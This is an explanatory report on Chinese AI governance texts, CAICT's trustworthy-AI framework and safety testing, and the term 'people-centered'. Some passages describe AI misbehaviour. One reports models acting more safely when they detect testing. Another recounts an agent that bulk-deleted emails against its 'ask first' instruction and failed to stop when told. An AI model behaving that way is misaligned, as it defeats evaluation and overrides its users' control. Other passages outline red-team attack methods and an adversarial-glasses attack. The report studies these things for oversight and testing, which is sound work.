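The principle also calls for close attention to the *anquan* of AI systems, and for the ability to assess it and to manage and control (管控) it. It does not specify whether companies, testing laboratories or regulators should have this ability.

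*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) describes some of the engineering that such principles require. Huang Tiejun, the second author, was a member of the committee. Engineers test robustness by looking for adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a neural network fail. For example, a hacker could alter the image of a street crossing so that a driving system ignored the pedestrians. No tester can try every possible change, so researchers also try to prove mathematically that a network will stay within set limits whatever the input. In 2020, no method could do this for large modern networks.

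For explainability, engineers can build a simple model that imitates a complex one and study the simple model. For traceability, they can record the origins of the training data, the model and each decision, so that government auditors can reconstruct an accident. Wu and colleagues judged these techniques not yet mature enough for widespread commercial use. That may be why the committee asked for some of the qualities to be achieved only "gradually".

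Principle VI divides responsibility among developers, users and those who benefit from AI, and calls for preventing illegal uses. Principle VII favors international cooperation "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". Principle VIII introduces "agile governance", meaning that the authorities should find and deal with risks as they arise and keep improving their methods, without holding back innovation. The committee ends this principle by asking for continued research on the potential risks of "increasingly advanced AI", in DigiChina's translation. The Chinese phrase, 未来更高级人工智能, literally means "more advanced AI of the future", so the committee was clearly thinking of systems that did not yet exist.

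### What changed between May and June

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Part of "Control Risks", with maturity, robustness and reliability | In the heading of principle V | Kept, more prominent |
| Trustworthiness | The result of fair, transparent and accountable design | One of the qualities in principle V | Kept, moved |
| Individual rights | Privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights | Rights in general, with a separate principle on privacy | Dignity, freedom and autonomy dropped |
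| Social order | No separate demand | "Societal security" as a precondition | Added |
| Responsibility | Developers should consider and reduce risks | Accountability for developers, users and beneficiaries | Expanded |
| Employment | Caution about applications with a huge effect on jobs | Help for disadvantaged groups to adapt | Mostly dropped |
| International relations | Cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" | Cooperation that respects each country's practices | Race dropped, respect for national practice added |
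| People and machines | "Optimizing Symbiosis" | "Human-machine harmony" | Reworded |
| Changing the rules | "Adaptation and Moderation" | "Agile governance" | Kept, with more on finding risks |
| Advanced AI | Research on augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | Research on the risks of more advanced AI in the future | Kept without the names |

The Beijing AI Principles made trustworthiness the overall aim of ethical design. In June the committee instead listed it last under "secure and controllable", after transparency, explainability, auditing and tracing, and gave fairness its own principle. A reader of the government text would take "trustworthy AI" to mean mainly AI that someone can inspect and supervise.

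"Agile governance" is less new than it looks in the table, since the Beijing AI Principles had already called for adaptive rules. "Societal security" is a larger addition, because the Beijing text says a lot about benefits to society but does not make the security of society a condition for developing AI.

### The industry pledge

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline on 31 May, between the other two texts. The draft had 18 articles and was open for comment until 30 June. A group of institutions led by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, founded the alliance in 2017. Its vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and DigiChina calls the alliance "pseudo-official". It was unclear whether all the members would sign a final version of the pledge.

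Article 5 has the same heading as principle V, "secure and controllable", but is more specific about control. Companies would ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control". Neither the Beijing AI Principles nor the government principles mention humans taking over a system. A company could test this requirement fairly directly by timing an operator's attempt to take control of a driverless car or a factory robot.

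Some other articles are just as practical. Under them, developers should be able to describe, monitor and reproduce how a system reaches its decisions. Companies should carry out ethical reviews, find ways to measure qualities such as controllability and explainability, and retrain people who have lost their jobs to AI. In Article 1, the alliance raises a larger worry without using the words AGI or superintelligence. It asks the industry to prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position".

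### Different people or a different kind of document?

Zeng also sat on the government committee, so its members almost certainly knew the argument for mentioning superintelligence. Two other members, Xue of Tsinghua and Huang of Peking University, came from universities that had endorsed the Beijing text, so three of the seven had some connection with it. The other four came from two universities in Shanghai, the online retailer JD.com and Megvii, a facial-recognition company.

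Those four may still have influenced the wording. Li Renhan of Shanghai University told China Daily that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that regulators should leave room for growth (Zhang, 2019, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*). In the same article, Xue talked about privacy, machine ethics, safety and deepfakes (realistic fake videos). An argument about superintelligence would not have easily persuaded this group.

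The kind of document probably mattered more. Zeng told Xinhua that the Beijing principles showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", and researchers abroad were already discussing AGI. The committee, however, was writing for the government, and its announcement presented the result as a broad consensus. Four months later Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told BAAI's own conference that the committee and its principles showed China's basic attitude to responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). A statement of national attitude that named superintelligence would have seemed to endorse a forecast on which experts disagreed. By writing "more advanced AI", the committee could ask for much the same research without endorsing that forecast.

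The industry alliance, which had different drafters, also left out both terms. So did the government committee in its 2021 text, even though that text said much more about human control. The change looks more like a difference in official style than a decision that the risk was unreal, though this remains an inference without the committee's working drafts.

### The right to halt an AI system

On 25 September 2021 the same committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* to put the Governance Principles into practice. The document has six basic norms and 18 specific ones, divided among people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. The fourth basic norm is to "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). The 2019 Governance Principles paired "controllable" with *anquan*, but the Ethical Norms pair it with "trustworthy" and put *anquan* beside privacy.

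The committee then explains, in the Chinese text on the science ministry's website, that humans must have full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. The committee ends with the general aim that AI should always remain under human control.

The verb for "halt" is *zhongzhi* (中止), which means to break off something in progress, sometimes only temporarily. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates it as "terminate", which is the usual meaning of 终止, a different word with the same pronunciation. The committee gave humans the power to interrupt a system but did not address whether anyone may shut it down permanently.

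It also left unclear who holds this power. The Chinese word is *renlei* (人类), "humans" or "humankind", where the committee could have written "users". Anyone can close a chatbot, but no railway would let each passenger switch off the signals. The more specific norms show how the committee may have imagined it:

- Suppliers should tell users clearly when a product contains AI, and offer a simple way to choose or leave its AI mode.
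- Users of AI should respect other people's right not to use it.
- Suppliers should prepare for emergencies and be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with the law.

The first two items let individuals refuse AI or stop using it. The third covers halting a system, but the "relevant parties" could be the operator, the customer or a regulator, so an ordinary person's right to halt a system is much vaguer than the right to stop using it.

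The list of technical requirements also grew. Developers should now improve comprehensibility in addition to the four qualities from principle V. Systems should gradually become verifiable and predictable, as well as auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. The Beijing principles had included "predictable", but the government principles had not. Another norm holds humans ultimately responsible, so a company cannot shift responsibility to its algorithm.

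The committee could not enforce the norms. Under the closing articles, they took effect on publication, and other organizations "may" draw up more detailed ones. CSET notes that the committee specified no enforcement method or punishments. The Beijing principles and the Governance Principles had no penalties either, and the industry pledge was a draft that companies could decline to sign. All four texts depended on persuasion, the standing of the people behind them, and whether later officials adopted their wording.

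China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative repeats almost word for word the passage on human well-being, societal security and people's rights from principle I of the Governance Principles.

### From principles to ethics review

Binding rules on AI ethics developed separately, from a system for reviewing research in all fields of science. In 2022 the leadership issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, and in 2023 trial measures required research organizations to review their own work, with outside experts checking high-risk projects. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives this background and translates the later AI version of the measures.

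The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued that version, again as trial measures, on 20 March 2026 and announced it on 3 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) and Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) both call it a "guideline". That word is too weak, because the measures contain duties and refer to penalties. They apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

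Suppose a company wants to develop software that adjusts patients' insulin doses without asking a doctor. The project leader first applies to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside service center if the company has no suitable committee. The application covers the algorithm, the data sources, the intended patients, the ethical risks and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or reject it.

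Software that makes its own decisions about patients' health would probably also need a second review by outside experts. According to China Electronics News, the government's list for this review covers three kinds of systems: human-machine systems that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health; systems that can mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health. The provincial authority or the responsible ministry organizes the experts, who have another 30 days to finish. After approval, the committee checks the project again, generally at least every six months, and can suspend or end it.

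Among the points that reviewers must focus on is whether a system is "controllable and trustworthy", the pairing from 2021. The Chinese text of the measures turns it into questions that a committee can put to a developer:

- Can the system cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference?
- Can users control, guide and intervene in its basic operation?
- Has the developer prepared continuous monitoring and a plan for emergencies?

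This item is more practical than the 2021 norm, but also narrower. Its questions are about "users" rather than humankind, and it omits the 2021 norm's rights to refuse an AI service and to leave an interaction. A stop button would count as a means of intervention, but the measures do not explicitly require one.

The measures cite the law on scientific progress, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as their basis, not the 2019 principles or the 2021 norms. They do borrow language, including the aim of promoting "fairness, justice, harmony and safety", which comes from the first article of the 2021 norms. The principles and norms therefore remain voluntary, but the review has made parts of their content binding.

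Even the binding part has gaps. The measures set no fines and refer violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A violation that those laws don't cover may go unpunished, because the measures have an ordinary document number rather than a ministerial order number, and under Chinese law documents of this lower rank cannot create new penalties. Projects can also skip the second review if they already need registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI and those procedures cover ethics.

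The measures omit the request for research on more advanced AI. A highly autonomous system needs the second review only if its makers intend it for dangerous settings. A powerful general-purpose model could fall under the entry on public opinion, but not because of its general ability alone, even if that ability far exceeded a human's.

Officials are still working out how to apply the measures. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a trial in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), which lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing risks. In November a national society for the ethics of science and technology opened at Fudan University in Shanghai. It will work on ethical norms and standards, according to People's Daily's *China establishes national sci-tech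 ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026), so the reviewers may eventually get more detailed criteria for "controllable and trustworthy" than their current three questions.

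## How did CAICT define and test trustworthy AI?

An ethics committee that asks whether a system is "controllable and trustworthy" needs a way to check. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had been working on that since 2021. That April, it invited Chinese companies to submit products for its first "Trustworthy AI" evaluation. In July, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CAICT wrote with the online retailer JD's research lab, JD Explore Academy, explained what CAICT meant by the term.

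### From principles to products

By 2021, governments and companies had published dozens of sets of AI principles, but engineers had little idea how to apply them. CAICT and JD said industry urgently needed to turn these "abstract AI principles into concrete practices". They named stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues.

Two years later, the CAICT researcher Wang Yuntao (2023) was blunter. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, slides on the website of the UN's trade and development body, Wang wrote that "empty talk" about trustworthy AI was not enough, that programmers find it hard to solve ethical problems, and that some scholars accuse companies of publishing principles as "moral whitewashing". Wang also mentioned face recognition apps that photographed users' whole bodies without telling them, which led experts to advise people to get dressed before using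 them.

The term had both foreign and Chinese origins. In the preface, CAICT and JD quote Xi's 2018 remarks on secure, reliable and controllable AI, then refer to the G20's 2019 AI principles and policy in the European Union and the United States. They also cite White House executive orders and projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation, according to Matt Sheehan's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (MacroPolo, 2021). In China, the computer scientist He Jifeng had proposed the idea at the Xiangshan Science Conference in November 2017.

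JD had a commercial reason to be interested in trustworthy AI, because customers buy less of a technology they distrust. In *Trustworthy AI*, Zhou (2020), then head of JD's cloud and AI business, wrote that many people didn't understand AI and saw it as "a nebulous cloud" instead of something that could create value.

### The five characteristics

CAICT and JD listed five characteristics of trustworthy AI. The methods in the table come from a chart in Wang Yuntao's slides, which also divides the work into design, testing and operation.

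| Characteristic | What it means in practice | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable (可靠可控) | The system works under attack and in unusual conditions, and a person can take over | Security and robustness tests, protection against attacks on the model, human takeover, monitoring |
| Transparent and explainable (透明可释) | People know they are dealing with AI and can find out why it reached a result | Labels, explainability assessment, tests of whether others can reproduce a result |
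| Data protection (数据保护) | Personal information does not leak | Compliance review, federated learning, differential privacy |
| Clear responsibility (明确责任) | Somebody answers for harm | Logs, training records, traceability tests, compensation scheme |
| Diversity and inclusiveness (多元包容) | The system works for different groups of people | Broad data samples, fairness tests, feedback channels |

"Controllable" here means that an operator can step in and that outsiders cannot hijack the machine. It has nothing to do with foreign suppliers. Wang's slides use "loss of control" to describe accidents involving Tesla cars.

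### A phone that unlocks for the wrong face

In one of Wang's examples of the methods, RealAI, a Chinese AI security company, reportedly unlocked 19 mobile phones using glasses with a specially designed pattern. The slides call them "confrontation" glasses, a literal translation of the Chinese word for "adversarial".

A face recognition system turns a photograph *x* into a list of numbers, *f(x)*. The phone has stored such a list for its owner, *f(o)*. It calculates how similar the two lists are and unlocks if the score *s* reaches a threshold *t*:

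*s(f(x), f(o)) ≥ t*

Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.7. An attacker who looks at the phone scores 0.2 and stays locked out. But if the attacker has a photograph of the owner and a separate face recognition model, they can calculate how each point in the picture affects the score. They change only the points that a pair of glasses would cover, keep the changes that raise the score, and repeat this many times. Then they print the pattern and put the glasses on. If they now score 0.75, the phone opens. The attacker doesn't need the phone's software, because a pattern that fools one network often fools others.

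In a robustness test, the testers carry out this attack themselves. They pair many attackers with many owners, vary the light and the angle, and count the successes. If 300 of 1,000 attempts unlock a phone, the attack works 30 percent of the time. The maker could raise the threshold to 0.8, but that would lock out more real owners. It could also train the network on pictures of people wearing such glasses, or add a sensor that measures the shape of the face. A second test would show whether the fix worked against the patterns the testers tried, though someone may still invent a pattern that defeats it.

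Explanation tools help the engineers find the cause. A simple one covers one part of the face at a time and records how far the score falls. If covering the eyes lowers the score far more than covering any other part, the engineers know why glasses are such an effective disguise. The tool shows which parts of a picture the network relies on, but not whether it should rely on them.

Data protection matters because the maker wants more faces to train on. With federated learning, the photographs never leave the phones. The maker sends a copy of the model to each phone, the phone improves the copy using its own pictures, and only the changed settings go back. The maker then averages the settings, giving more weight to phones with more pictures:

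*w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ*

Here *wₖ* stands for the settings from phone *k*, *nₖ* for the number of pictures on it, and *n* for the total. The changed settings can still reveal something about the pictures, so engineers often combine this with differential privacy, which adds random noise. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two sets of data *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*,

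*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn about a single person. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. If the maker counted the owners whose phones failed to recognize them, at this setting it would add noise that typically shifts the count by about 10. That shift would be negligible in a count of 42,000 but could hide the problem entirely in a count of 15.

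This conflicts with the fifth characteristic. A fairness test compares error rates between groups, since a phone that unlocks for one stranger in 100,000 on average might unlock for one in 10,000 when the owner belongs to a group with few pictures in the training data. Privacy noise does the most damage for small groups. A developer who improves one characteristic can therefore make another worse, and the list does not rank the five.

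For responsibility, the phone should log the software version, the score and the threshold at each attempt, so that investigators can work out what failed if a thief empties the owner's bank account. Contracts and courts determine whether the phone maker, the bank or the owner pays.

*Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, a 2021 survey by researchers at JD, covers much of the same ground for an international readership. It lists robustness, generalization, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy preservation and accountability. The survey treats generalization, a system's ability to handle data it has not seen before, as a separate item, but does not list controllability.

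### Laws, insurance and AGI

CAICT and JD advised the government to write more legislation on trustworthy AI and to develop commercial AI insurance. Insurance would back the clear-responsibility principle with money. A patient injured by a diagnostic system could receive compensation even if its maker went bankrupt, and an insurer could charge less for products that had passed good tests. But insurers need to know how often harms occur. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT admitted that the probability of harms such as job losses or the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons is hard to calculate.

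CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommended "taking a cautious approach to research" on AGI, according to CSET's introduction to the translation. AGI seems to be a minor subject in the document. The preface doesn't mention it, and all five characteristics apply to products that companies were already selling, such as phones and driving systems.

### What CAICT tests

The evaluation program was voluntary from the start. CAICT invited companies to submit products and tested the ones it received. Sheehan expected the first tests to be crude because nobody had good measures for concepts like explainability, but thought such testing could become an important part of AI governance in China and abroad.

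CAICT also sold testing as a service. Its catalogue *产品服务导册* (2021), from the same month as the white paper, offers testing, certification and consulting to governments and companies. In the catalogue, CAICT says it had taken a leading part in drafting 17 national and 112 ministry documents since 2013. Companies could therefore buy an evaluation from an organization that helped write the rules for their industry.

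CAICT soon turned to large language models. In July 2023 it published a follow-up white paper with Tsinghua University and Ant Group, a financial technology company, according to BestHub. That December, SenseTime and CAICT published *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a report on the trustworthiness of large models, for which they interviewed companies that supply and use them. Ant, Alibaba and Baidu contributed. Like SenseTime, all three build large models, so the companies were helping to define the qualities on which customers would judge them.

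CAICT moved away from "trustworthy" in its report titles. Its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) treated trustworthiness and safety together, its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) was about "risk governance", and the January 2026 report was about *anquan* governance. "Trustworthy AI" remained in use mainly as a label on evaluations.

In April 2024, CAICT and the alliance behind the 2019 industry pledge started the AI Safety Benchmark, a separate series of tests for models. By CAICT's count, more than 30 organizations have taken part. The testers use over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding a harmful instruction inside a harmless-looking request. The original tests covered legal red lines, data security and social ethics. A 2025 revision reorganized them under content, protection, applications, particular settings and frontier risks.

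CAICT found that language models gave false or unfaithful answers in more than 10 percent of outputs, and that models handling both images and text did so in more than 30 percent. In July 2025 it rated the coding safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. For tests of this kind, CAICT builds malicious requests around code from real open-source projects and checks how the model responds. The test set has over 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable risk". That last category seems to be the mildest, so "controllable" here describes a risk small enough to tolerate.

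The alliance also published a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, which 22 companies had signed by the time of the January 2026 report. In July 2025, 18 of them disclosed 43 practices in risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure, transparency and frontier safety research. They described, for example, their safety teams, their methods for attacking their own models and their emergency plans. CAICT suggests that testing could confirm whether the disclosures are true, which implies that nobody routinely checks them yet.

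In 2026 CAICT extended its tests to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In June CAICT and Xinhua's website published a guide that grades assistant agents from L1, for basic legal compliance, to L5, for agents that can withstand sophisticated and persistent attackers. Assessors read documents, check settings and try to break in. According to Xinhua, a human must approve each operation in which an agent moves money, and agents in government offices need a review for "ideological security". The first results of CAICT's agent evaluations came out on 8 July.

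### Measurement or marketing?

Companies use passing CAICT's assessments as advertising. The speech technology company Unisound announced that its enterprise agent had passed the first security assessment of its kind and that its document-checking tool had completed "trustworthy" registration, according to Qianlong's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026). The online bank CITIC aiBank boasted that it was the only one in the first batch to pass in its category, according to 中金在线's *从"会回答"走向"会执行"，中信百信银行Orange智能体平台构建企业级安全底座* (2026). CAICT has also been recruiting vendors for an assessment of AI platforms for marketing and customer service.

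In November 2026 CAICT warned that impostors were selling evaluations of AI training data in its name, on pretexts such as helping companies qualify to send data abroad. This suggests that CAICT's label has commercial value. 澎湃新闻's *中国信通院人工智能研究所：个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026) reports CAICT's description of the real service, which evaluates a dataset against published standards for the client that commissions it, usually takes four to six weeks, and does not promise a particular result.

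A test can be useful even if it has a commercial purpose. The safety mark on a kettle helps to sell it but is still useful to the buyer, because every kettle takes the same test and the ways a kettle can hurt people are well known. In the January 2026 report, CAICT concedes that the AI industry has no authoritative common system for testing model safety, that different institutions' results are hard to compare, and that many risks depend so heavily on the setting that testers struggle to reproduce them.

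CAICT also publishes its results unevenly. Companies that pass advertise it by name, while most of the worrying findings are anonymous, as ChinAI points out. If 40 companies apply, 25 pass, and only those 25 announce it, a customer who sees 25 certificates can't tell this test from one that everybody passes. The July 2025 ratings are better evidence that the tests measure something, since they rated 11 of the 15 models medium or high risk. But customers can't avoid the two high-risk models without knowing which they are.

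CAICT also cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory acted more safely when they detected that they were being tested. It recommends disguising tests as ordinary tasks and monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

Certifying an AI agent before it starts a task gives little assurance that it will still follow its instructions later. Fu Shan, a security specialist at a CAICT laboratory, discussed a case from February 2026 in 科学网's *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (2026). A company executive had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent, to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the software compressed its record of the conversation and lost that instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk and did not stop promptly when told to, so the executive shut down the computer. Fu blames the fact that agents lack a separate identity,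 so a system cannot reliably tell the user's actions from the agent's or set different limits for each. Fu argues that trusting an agent requires constant checks on who it is acting for, what it may do and what it is doing now.

The June guide also has a conflict of interest. It stresses that agents need an authoritative source of knowledge to keep their answers accurate and their values aligned. Xinhua, whose website was one of the guide's lead authors, recommends its own news archive as that source. The guide describes security as a core asset for standing out from competitors.

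The tests measure parts of trustworthiness, especially resistance to known attacks. How much a certificate means depends on what CAICT tested and how many others failed, and buyers often cannot find this out.

### How the definition compares with foreign ones

Sheehan noticed that the five characteristics match a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly. The OECD's definition, which Japan's communications ministry quotes in *人間とAIの健全な協働に向けて*, is also similar.

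| CAICT and JD | Deloitte | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Robust and reliable; safe and secure | Robust, safe and secure |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparent and explainable | Transparent and explainable |
| Data protection | Privacy | Respect for privacy |
| Clear responsibility | Responsible and accountable | Accountable developers and users |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Fair and impartial | Fair |
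| – | – | Respect for human rights |

Only CAICT and JD put "controllable" in a heading, though the OECD's full principles also provide for human intervention. The bigger difference, in the last row, is that the OECD does not consider a system trustworthy if it violates human rights, however well it works. The G20 principles, which China endorsed and which CAICT and JD cite, adopt the OECD's language on human rights and democratic values. CAICT and JD kept the technical qualities in these texts but left out the political ones.

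The OECD has nonetheless listed the paper in its catalogue of national AI policies since July 2025, under the title *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025).

### Limits on the state

The omission matters most when the government is the user. For example, a police force might scan faces in a public square with a system that still identifies people wearing glasses altered to fool it and lets an officer override any match. The system might also show which features led to an identification, encrypt the images, log every search and make equally few mistakes with every ethnic group. It could then satisfy all five characteristics without anyone having asked whether the police should scan the square at all, and making it more accurate would make the surveillance more effective.

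CESI, another think tank under the same ministry, treated surveillance as an ordinary application. CSET's introduction to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) lists mass surveillance alongside smart logistics as subjects of the paper's case studies.

The remedies in CAICT's framework are for users. Wang Yuntao wants companies to respect users' right to know and to set up channels for complaints and feedback. Someone whom a police camera misidentifies is not a user, and the company that made the camera cannot cancel an arrest. The framework's five characteristics do not include a right to challenge the official who relied on the match.

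CAICT and JD were writing for companies, which partly explains the gap. Deloitte's framework, also written for companies, has the same one. Other Chinese rules also cover officials. The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, applies to state bodies, though it gives them wide exceptions. But CAICT works for a ministry and helps draft government policy, so it was better placed than a consulting firm to ask what the state itself may do with AI.

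## What does "people-centered" mean in Chinese AI policy?

"People-centered" (以人为本, *yi ren wei ben*) is the official term that comes closest to stating whose interests AI should serve, but "people" can mean individuals, humanity or the population that the Party governs. Which meaning is intended matters most to someone with a complaint against the state. An individual can have rights that a government must respect even when most people would gain from ignoring them. But if the term means the whole population, and the Party decides what the population needs, one person can hardly cite the term against an official.

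### Advice to rulers

The phrase 以人為本 ("taking people as the root") appears in the *Guanzi*, a collection of political writings traditionally attributed to Guan Zhong, a chief minister who died in 645 BC. According to one passage, a ruler who wants to dominate the other states must begin by taking people as the root, because the state is firm when the root is in good order and in danger when it is not. Qi Zhixiang (2021), in *"以人為本"*, finds in the same book a program of benevolent government in which punishment is secondary and farming and grain receive much attention.

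In this passage, "people" means the common people. In classical Chinese, *ren* (人, person) and *min* (民, the common people) were often interchangeable, and Tang dynasty writers had an extra reason to prefer *ren* because *min* was taboo as part of an emperor's name. The *Guanzi* gives a ruler a good reason to look after his subjects but no way for them to make him do so.

### Hu Jintao's correction to growth

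The phrase's modern political use began under Hu Jintao, who became general secretary of the Party in 2002. In October 2003 the Party's Central Committee called on officials to "take people as the main thing" and to pursue comprehensive, coordinated and sustainable development. The translation is from Fewsmith's *Promoting the Scientific Development Concept*, which traces how Hu built a doctrine around this sentence.

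Hu was trying to correct a fixation on economic growth. Local officials who wanted promotion had falsified their output figures and put up showpiece buildings, while the poor interior fell behind. Hu first spoke of a "scientific development concept" on trips to Jiangxi and Hunan, two inland provinces, and *China Youth News* explained that the people's welfare would now be the basic standard for measuring performance. Zeng Qinghong, who ran Party affairs, was unenthusiastic. In March 2004 he called the adoption of GDP as an index "a major historical step forward" and said nobody had found a better one.

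The Scientific Outlook on Development contrasts "people" with economic output. The doctrine has little to do with machines, and limits on the state are at most a secondary theme. The Party wrote it into its constitution in 2007, and China Daily's *科学发展观 Scientific Outlook on Development* (2008) explained it to English learners as "people-orientated" development that gives priority to people's needs and protects their rights.

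Xu Chun (2004), a philosopher at Peking University, wrote in *以人为本与人类中心主义辨析* that "people-centered" (以人为本) should carry on the tradition of respect for human worth and dignity, equal human rights and the development of individual personality. Xu also wanted the phrase to cover the survival of humanity as a species, since people who destroy the natural world endanger themselves. *Ren* (人) could therefore mean either the individual or the species long before anyone applied the phrase to AI.

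### Persons and "the people"

Xi Jinping's slogan is 以人民为中心 (*yi renmin wei zhongxin*), "centered on the people", which the Party adopted in 2015. English translations often render it the same way as Hu's phrase, but Hu's uses *ren* and Xi's uses *renmin* (人民), the word in "People's Republic" and "People's Liberation Army". *Renmin* refers to a political body, so Chinese speakers don't count individual *renmin* as they do *ren*.

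Yang Jinhai (2008), then a senior official at the Party's translation bureau, compared Hu's phrase *yi ren wei ben* with Mao's slogan "serve the people" in *"以人为本"与"为人民服务"辨析*. Yang explained that *renmin* in Mao's slogan was mainly a political concept defined by its opposite, "enemies", whom it excluded. By 2008 the word had expanded to include everyone who took part in building socialism, but Yang thought *yi ren wei ben* was still wider. It covered human rights, the full development of each person, care for the environment and relations with other countries. It also required the authorities to consider every member of society and protect the rights they ought to have.

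Yang was arguing against Party members who dismissed the phrase as a "bourgeois slogan". To reassure them, he also wrote that under socialism it chiefly means taking the *renmin* as the root. Hu had explained it similarly in 2004, as starting from the fundamental interests of the masses, protecting their economic, political and cultural rights and interests, and sharing the fruits of development with all. The two slogans therefore overlap, and a text that uses the wider one does not necessarily refer to individuals.

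The State Council's 2017 AI plan seems to have used Xi's version, since DigiChina's translation has "people-centric development thinking", the usual English for it. In AI diplomacy, however, Chinese officials mostly use *yi ren wei ben*. This makes sense, because foreign governments can support putting people first without promising to serve a political body led by the Chinese Communist Party.

### How "human-centered" became 以人为本

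The international wording came from Japan's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China. In June 2019, G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy committed themselves to "a human centered approach to AI" and attached non-binding principles taken from the OECD (G20, 2019). Under the principle headed "human-centered values and fairness", everyone who develops or operates AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including freedom, dignity and autonomy. Under the transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge its result (G20, 2019).

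In their white paper on trustworthy AI, CAICT and JD cited these principles and wrote that the G20 had emphasized the need to be 以人为本. The translation is reasonable, and the alternatives are clumsier. But the phrase is also a Party doctrine that Chinese officials had recited since 2003, so a reader in Beijing could think the G20 was agreeing with an existing Chinese principle. The phrase doesn't mention the rights that the G20 listed under the corresponding heading, so a later author could repeat it without mentioning those rights.

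The science ministry's expert committee paired *yi ren wei ben* with respect for human rights in the first of its 2021 Ethical Norms. In the next sentence, it called for putting the public interest first. It did not explain what should happen when human rights and the public interest conflict.

Chinese standards writers also use the idea in its plainest sense, that humans rank above machines. In May 2026 TC260 published ethics guidelines for AI applications under which "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that the committee wants people to keep the power to judge, supervise, intervene and correct at key stages. The committee also advises users to treat AI as a tool for real life and not to let emotional-companion services replace other people. In many cases the human in charge will be an official.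 A police force could follow the advice on oversight by having an officer confirm an arrest, just as a hospital could by having a doctor confirm a diagnosis.

### The phrase in China's AI diplomacy

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment program. Within days, China's ambassador to the UN asked the secretary-general to circulate it to all members (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The initiative's first proposal is to "uphold a people-centered approach in developing AI". This phrase comes just before a passage on well-being, societal security and rights taken from the 2019 Governance Principles.

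The word for the beneficiaries in that passage is *renlei* (人类), humankind. This is the species sense of *ren*, and one person cannot claim "the rights and interests of humanity" in court. Asia News Network's *AI for good*, a commentary from China Daily, uses "the people" instead of humanity, under the heading "AI for the People". This may just be loose English, but it shows how easily a writer can move between the senses.

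The rest of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, assigns rights mostly to countries. It states that every country, regardless of its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to build AI and benefit from it. Companies that sell AI abroad should respect the buyer country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order", a concern that also underlies its domestic rules on content. The initiative includes clauses on individual privacy and on discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, but it does not use the term "human rights".

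In July 2025, China published a longer document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), at a conference in Shanghai. Its English text does not use the term "people-centered". The first of its six principles is AI "for good and in service of humanity", where the Chinese text has 为民 ("for the people"). National sovereignty comes second and development goals third. A commentary in China Daily placed the development principle at the center of the plan and described a shift from "technology-centric to development-centric" governance.

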